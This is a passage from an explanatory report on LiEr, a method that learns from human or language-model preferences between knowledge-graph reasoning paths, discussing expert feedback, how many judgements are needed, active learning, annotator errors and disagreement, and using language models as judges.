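Fault-finding systems can be compared with other methods in this setting. In *Anwendung von Causal-Discovery-Algorithmen zur Root-Cause-Analyse in der Fahrzeugmontage*, Poßner, Bahr, Wehner and colleagues (2024) studied screwing errors in vehicle assembly. They simulated data with known causes to compare the accuracy and running time of three algorithms. *Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* (2025) compares its system with other methods using causes identified by experts. One of the other methods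 attributed a failure to grasp a chip to badly grounded equipment, a cause unrelated to the production line in question. Such errors are easier to notice when several systems answer the same query.

### Three experts respond to LiEr

Wehner demonstrated LiEr to three process experts and data specialists who had already used RootFinder. They thought aloud during these informal sessions. They liked not having to write rules. One said they could "just pick the path that makes more sense", and choosing between two explanations reminded them how engineers debate possible causes on the factory floor. They also saw their preferences change the ranking of paths within a few rounds, which made them feel they were steering the model.

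The experts considered LiEr a good way to preserve what experienced colleagues know and share it with other shifts and teams. Their main criticism was that somebody must discover a new kind of fault by other means before LiEr can learn to recognise it.

An algorithm that learns causes from measurements can sometimes do both. At BMW, Kertel and colleagues' algorithm found a link between one station and the quality of the parts it processed. Experts investigated and realised that the station's maintenance was overdue. Wehner suggests combining the approaches by having an automatic method propose causes and LiEr then learn from engineers which ones make sense.

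The experts also asked how many comparisons LiEr needs to learn a behaviour reliably. One wanted explanations to show when a station's measurements had gone out of bounds. This would add some of the evidence missing from the path and help judges choose between two causes in the same process step.

Three people saw LiEr and four tested RootFinder, but the groups may have overlapped, so the sessions involved between four and seven people. The sessions show that engineers can understand both kinds of feedback and are willing to give it when a researcher is present. It is unknown whether they would continue during weeks of normal work. Wehner also has no measurements of how long engineers need for a comparison, how often they agree, or whether their replies lead to more accurate diagnoses. A factory could find out by giving engineers past faults with confirmed causes and recording how quickly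 and how often they identify the right station, with and without the tool.

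## How many judgements are needed and who can supply them

The engineers who tried LiEr asked how many comparisons it needs to work reliably, and Wehner lists this as an open question. There are too many pairs to judge them all. In the factory trial, the walker took 20 walks for each of 1,070 training queries. Twenty different paths make 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs per query, or 203,300 pairs in total. The simulated judge made 120 comparisons, about one for every 1,700 pairs.

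Most of these pairs are unnecessary. A judge who never made mistakes could find the best of 20 paths in 19 comparisons, by comparing each new path with the best one so far. That would still take 20,330 comparisons for all the queries. LiEr can use fewer only if its reward model correctly generalizes from the judge's answers to paths that nobody has compared.

### A budget in hours

The time that judges need is easy to calculate:

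hours = items × judges per item × seconds per judgement ÷ 3,600

*Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023) reports that three people rated the names of each of 10,000 entities. Each person spent about five minutes per entity, for a total of about 2,500 hours. Raters first had to pass a test on 50 names.

The number of seconds each judgement takes is the hardest part to estimate. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, timed people checking facts about films against outside sources. Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, timed experts checking whether a program had linked terms in medical abstracts to the right concepts. The table also includes the time Huang and colleagues' medical experts spent on predictions with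 paths.

| Task | Source | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| Check a fact, each about a different entity | Gao and colleagues | 73 |
| Check a fact, about seven per entity | Gao and colleagues | 28 |
| Check a medical term's concept | Martinelli and colleagues | 17 |
| Assess a drug prediction with its paths | Huang and colleagues | 58 |

*Mobile Link Prediction* (Ballandies and Pournaras, 2020) gives a much lower figure. Eleven people used a phone app for a week, swiping to accept or reject predicted links, such as whether two of their contacts knew each other. They judged an average of 2,627 links each. The paper estimates that this took 3.6 hours per person, assuming five seconds per link rather than measuring the time. At 17 seconds per link, the same work would take more than 12 hours.

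Comparing two reasoning paths is different from all of these tasks. The annotator can take the facts as true, which saves time, but has to read two chains and think about what follows from them. A developer could start by assuming 30 seconds per comparison for everyday subjects and 60 for specialist ones, then replace both figures with times from a pilot.

Suppose a crowd judges 5,000 pairs about geography, with three people judging each pair. At 30 seconds per judgement, the 15,000 judgements take 125 hours, or 75 minutes each for 100 people.

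When experts are scarce, it makes more sense to start from the hours they have available. Four engineers with two hours each can give 480 judgements if each judgement takes 60 seconds. Having all four judge the same 40 pairs uses 160 judgements and shows how often they agree. The remaining 320 judgements can each cover a different pair, bringing the total to 360 pairs. One engineer would need about 3,400 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, to judge all 203,300 pairs once.

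### Measuring takes fewer judgements than training

If a developer only wants to know what share of a model's paths are good, a random sample is enough. Its size depends on the share *p* and on the margin of error that the developer will accept:

sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

A margin of error of five percentage points requires judging 384 paths if half of them are good and 138 if 90% are. The size of the graph hardly matters. When Gao and colleagues simulated checking graphs of 26 million to 130 million facts, the time needed stayed nearly the same.

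No formula gives the number of judgements needed for training, because they have to cover every type of query and every shortcut the model might take. A developer can instead hold back some judged pairs and train reward models on 30, 60 and 120 of the others. If the reward model trained on 120 pairs predicts the held-back answers clearly better than the one trained on 60, more judgements will probably help.

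### Getting more from each judgement

Judging rules instead of individual paths takes fewer judgements. The approved paths in the factory trial follow only two patterns, and an engineer could review both in a few minutes. BIMR used the same idea to reduce about 16 million paths to 96,019 rules. But the judge still has to look at examples to find a rule's exceptions. A rule that fails in 10% of cases will pass a check of ten random examples 35% of the time. To be 95% sure that a rule fails less often than that, the judge needs 29 examples without a failure.

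Grouping questions about the same entity or term saves time. Gao and colleagues found that people needed about 45 seconds to work out which entity a fact was about and 25 seconds to check the fact. Checking 174 facts about 174 entities took 3.53 hours, while checking 178 facts about 24 entities took 1.4 hours. Both samples estimated the graph's accuracy to within five points. In Martinelli and colleagues' study, experts took 13 seconds when a term was the same as the one before and 24.6 seconds when it was new. Grouping took them about 29% less time than a simulated random order would have.

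A developer could show all the pairs about one country, such as Hungary, together and shuffle the order of the countries for each judge. The groups should be small, because each further question about the same entity adds less information. In Gao and colleagues' tests, three to five facts per entity was close to the best number.

*KGEval* (2016) uses logical links between facts to infer labels that nobody supplied. In its opening example, people check three facts and the program estimates the accuracy of all eight. However, when Gao and colleagues compared the method with grouped sampling on a sample of YAGO, *KGEval* needed 204 labels and grouped sampling needed about 32.

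When judges compare paths, a program could infer that a judge who prefers path A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This saves a question, but one careless answer then produces further wrong answers. Inferring the answer also hides cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which the developer needs to see to find inconsistent judges.

Where shortcuts are rare, a developer can pretrain the walker on correct answers. It then produces fewer paths that lead nowhere, so judges waste less time on useless pairs, though Wehner does not say how many judgements this saves.

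### Asking where the model is unsure

LiEr asks about pairs on which its reward networks disagree. Researchers who have compared this approach with random choice have reached different results.

*B-Pref* (2021) reports that, in tests with simulated teachers, choosing pairs by disagreement or by the uncertainty of a single network gave clearly better results than choosing them at random, even though the teachers called more of the chosen pairs ties. Choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible did not beat random choice.

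Whether choosing questions helps also depends on how a program estimates its uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares several estimation methods, each with chosen questions and with random ones. Ensembles of networks, which LiEr uses, learned significantly better from chosen questions. A method that randomly switches off parts of one network did not, and the paper's own new method did as well with random questions as with chosen ones.

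The evidence from language models is less encouraging. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested a reward model for summaries. A program drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one that seemed most informative. None of the selection methods, including one based on disagreement within an ensemble, significantly beat random choice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares selected and random judgements, in equal numbers, for newer language models and finds that random choice is hard to beat.

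A possible reason is that a model's prediction about a pair can be uncertain either because the model has not learned enough or because the two options are equally good. Asking a person helps only in the first case. For example, more answers about the ConceptNet pairs that split 16 people evenly would have improved the network very little.

Selecting questions can work worse than choosing them at random. *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016), which tested simpler models, concludes that every selection method did significantly worse than random choice on some real datasets. A developer can't know in advance whether a new graph will be such a case, so it would be sensible to choose half of the pairs by disagreement and half at random. The developer can then train a reward model on each half and compare the two models' predictions on further random pairs.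 Random pairs also give a fairer picture of the model's accuracy, because pairs chosen for disagreement are unusually hard.

### LiEr with wrong answers

Wehner tested how mistakes affect LiEr by randomly reversing a percentage of the simulated judge's preferences. The tests used the countries task of middle difficulty and the version of the hardest task with the pepper relation, with 20 runs at each level of error. LiEr kept most of its accuracy with up to 30% of the preferences reversed, though the results varied more from run to run. Beyond 30%, its accuracy fell considerably. Errors did more damage on the pepper version than on the easier task.

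The preference formula explains why LiEr can tolerate so many errors. Suppose 70% of the answers favour the region path and 30% favour the pepper path. The reward model fits these answers best when it scores the region path ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85 higher, so the walker still gets a higher reward for going through the region. The difference disappears only when half of the answers are wrong.

Errors average out less reliably when there are few answers. If ten comparisons bear on the same question and each has a 30% chance of being wrong, there is a 15% chance that at least half are wrong. With 100 comparisons, the chance is negligible. A few hundred expert judgements, spread over many kinds of path, may therefore tolerate less error than Wehner's tests suggest.

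An error rate of thirty per cent is also not extreme for people. In the ConceptNet study, about thirty per cent of individual answers differed from the majority's, though often on pairs in which the two options were about equally good, where a mistake probably matters less.

### When judges make the same mistake

Wehner points out that human mistakes are not random. Asking more people reduces random errors because they partly cancel out, but it does not correct a mistake that all the judges share. The table shows how often the majority is wrong if each judge is wrong about 30% of the pairs.

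| Judges per pair | Mistakes are independent | Everyone is wrong about the same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 30% |
| 9 | 10% | 30% |

Misleading relation names can cause such mistakes. For example, judges who take cityLocatedInCountry literally in the Locations graph will reject the sound path from Utrecht through Amsterdam to the Netherlands.

Suppose that 30 out of 100 comparisons set a good path that uses a particular relation against a worse path. If judges make random errors 30% of the time, about 21 of those 30 answers will be right, so the reward model can still learn that the path is good. If all the judges misread the relation but get the other 70 comparisons right, the total error is still 30%, but all 30 answers about this kind of path are wrong, and the reward model will learn to reject it.

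Agreement between judges does not reveal the mistakes they share. Two judges who make independent mistakes 30% of the time agree on 58% of the pairs, while two who share all their mistakes agree on every pair. A developer is more likely to find shared mistakes by including pairs with known answers and at least one judge with different knowledge, such as the person who built the graph.

### Language models as judges

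Wehner suggests that large language models could supply preferences in place of people, but leaves open how closely their preferences would match people's. Several studies from 2026 compare language models with people on the related task of checking individual facts. Most report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) had a model and three people judge whether passages from climate papers supported 1,000 triples. *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* (2026) ran a similar check on 100 triples and compared the model's judgements with the majority judgement of three people. *AutoPKG* (2026) concerns facts about products. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), a model and two people checked claims in biographies.

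| Model | Source | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* | kappa 0.64–0.70 | kappa 0.62–0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* | kappa 0.77–0.78 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | *AutoPKG* | kappa 0.83 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, English claims | *Truth in Contrast* | 76% (kappa 0.53) | 88% (kappa 0.73) |

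In the climate study, the model agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another, and it matched their majority on 97.7% of the triples. The kappa for the majority comparison was only 0.80, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 89% agreement. Chance agreement is this high when nearly all the triples are supported, because a judge who approves everything is then usually right.

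The models in the first two rows had a passage to check each triple against. Without one, a model has to rely on what it learned in training. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) tested four models this way in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*. On a sample of DBpedia in which 85% of the facts were true, DeepSeek-V3 accepted only 47%.

A judge can closely estimate the share of true facts in a knowledge graph and still misjudge many individual facts. In a sample of NELL, 91% of the facts were true, and Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88%. But for every 1,000 facts, it rejected about 82 true ones and accepted about 51 of the 90 false ones, so the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind today's best, so their error rates are out of date, but any judge's errors can cancel out in this way.

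Checking a fact is also different from checking whether a path supports its answer, as the pepper path shows. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) tested two language models on a task closer to checking paths. They judged whether short texts matched the triples they were based on. Ten texts contradicted their triples or garbled an entity, and one model caught all ten while the other caught eight. But twelve texts in the same sample added something the triples didn't support, and the models flagged only one. A spurious path has a similar fault, because its answer goes beyond what its facts support.

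The result also shows that two models can share a blind spot, just as people can. *Selective Reception* (2026), which builds graphs from medieval biblical commentary, lists other known biases of language models, including a preference for their own output, for longer answers and for options in certain positions. It cites evidence that on expert tasks, models agree with experts less than experts agree with one another. Its precautions are to use a judge from a different company than the model that built the graphs, to calculate the scores from the judge's findings with a fixed program, and to compare the results with experts.

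A developer who wants a language model to compare paths should first test it on pairs that experts have judged, and report the results separately for each kind of path. If 50 of 200 test pairs contain a spurious path to a right answer, a model that gets 40 of those 50 wrong and everything else right still agrees with the experts 80% of the time. The developer should also show the model each pair in both orders, to check whether position affects its choice.

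### Using cheap judgements to direct expensive ones

Language models are appealing because they are cheap. Marchesin and colleagues paid about $7 to have all four models check 9,344 facts from DBpedia. At that rate, judging the factory trial's 203,300 pairs would cost about $150, though the cost could be a few times higher because pairs of paths are longer than single facts. *AutoPKG* estimates that its model saved about 2,560 hours of human work.

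For comparison, Marchesin and colleagues assume that an expert costs $5.71 per fact. They also estimate that a judgement takes roughly 40 seconds, which implies a rate of about $500 an hour. The true difference in cost is therefore probably smaller than they report, but even at a tenth of that rate people would cost far more.

One study used the models to choose which facts people should check. The models scored every fact, and a program grouped entities with similar scores. People then checked a sample from each group, and only their answers counted towards the estimate of the graph's accuracy. If the models were wrong, the groups became less useful and people had to check more facts, but the errors did not bias the estimate.

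On NELL, this reduced the average number of facts people had to check from 116 to 54. The savings were smaller on DBpedia (from 224 to 195) and on FactBench, a test set with artificial errors (from 252 to 200). A developer could do the same with reasoning paths by having a language model score them all and asking people to judge some from every range of scores. People would then also see paths the model had wrongly approved.

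### Leaving the tiring checks to a program

Some judgements are so tedious that people do them badly. *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2021) aims to correct graphs that show how a new event makes a claim more or less likely. Two people reviewed 100 of these graphs and found that 70% repeated the same information in several nodes. The two reviewers found it taxing to compare so many nodes, and the researchers decided that correcting the graphs by hand would take too much work.

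They therefore wrote a simple program that finds repeated nodes by looking for overlapping words. A second model supplied the corrected graphs for training. The average number of repetitions per graph fell from 2.11 to 1.25. Adding the corrected graphs to the input of a model that judged the claims raised its accuracy by at least 1.2 percentage points. On two of the datasets, the uncorrected graphs had already provided 0.5 points of that gain.

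The feedback mentioned in the title thus came mostly from a program that imitated people. The program could find repetition but could not judge whether one event affects another, and the researchers collected no feedback on those links. For reasoning paths, a program can similarly remove loops, duplicates and factory paths that run in an impossible order, so that people can focus on judging whether the remaining paths are relevant.

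### When experts disagree

A majority vote is a poor way to settle every disagreement, because experts disagree for different reasons.

| Why they disagree | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Somebody made a slip | Average the answers |
| They understood the question differently | Rewrite the instruction and ask again |
| One expert knows a relevant fact | Check the fact and tell the others |
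| They want different things from the model | Consider separate reward models |

A majority vote can discard the only informed answer. For example, if a maintenance engineer rejects a path because the factory replaced a sensor last week, and two colleagues who don't know this approve it, they would outvote the engineer. The reasons judges write with their answers will often reveal such cases.

*TripleGrader* (2026) presents a tool for handling disagreements about the facts in a graph. Several people grade each triple, for example from 0 to 10, and the tool keeps their discussion and revisions with the grades. It measures agreement with a version of kappa suited to grades. A common version weights each disagreement by the square of the difference, so grades of 2 and 9 count 49 times as much as grades of 8 and 9. The weighting draws attention to serious conflicts, which an average would hide,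 since grades of 0, 0, 10 and 10 have the same average as four grades of 5.

Averaging is also wrong when experts have different aims. Suppose six researchers compare explanations for a drug's effect on a disease. Three prefer paths through genes because they want to know how the drug works. The others prefer paths through similar drugs that doctors already use, because they want evidence from patients. If the developer pools their answers, each kind of path wins half of the comparisons, so the reward model gives both the same score and the resulting model suits neither group.

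Two reward models would solve this, but each would learn from only half of the answers. To check whether the split is worthwhile, the developer can hold back some answers from each group. If a model trained on one group's answers predicts that group's held-back answers better than a model trained on everyone's, the groups probably need separate models. If it doesn't, either the groups differ too little or there is too little data, and the pooled model is the safer choice.

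### Keeping a record that people can revise

Wehner recommends keeping a versioned log of preferences that teams can share. Each entry should record the answer, the reason for it, the versions of the graph and the instruction, and the judge's role. When an expert changes an answer, the developer should add a new entry and mark the old one as replaced. The developer can then retrain the reward model without the old answer, or restore that answer if the correction turns out to be wrong.

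Suppose engineers prefer a path through a welding station in March, and the factory replaces the station in June. The developer can search the record for every comparison that involves the old station, leave those answers out of the next training run and ask the engineers about the new station. Answers about other stations remain valid. Without the record, the developer would have to either keep outdated answers or collect every answer again.
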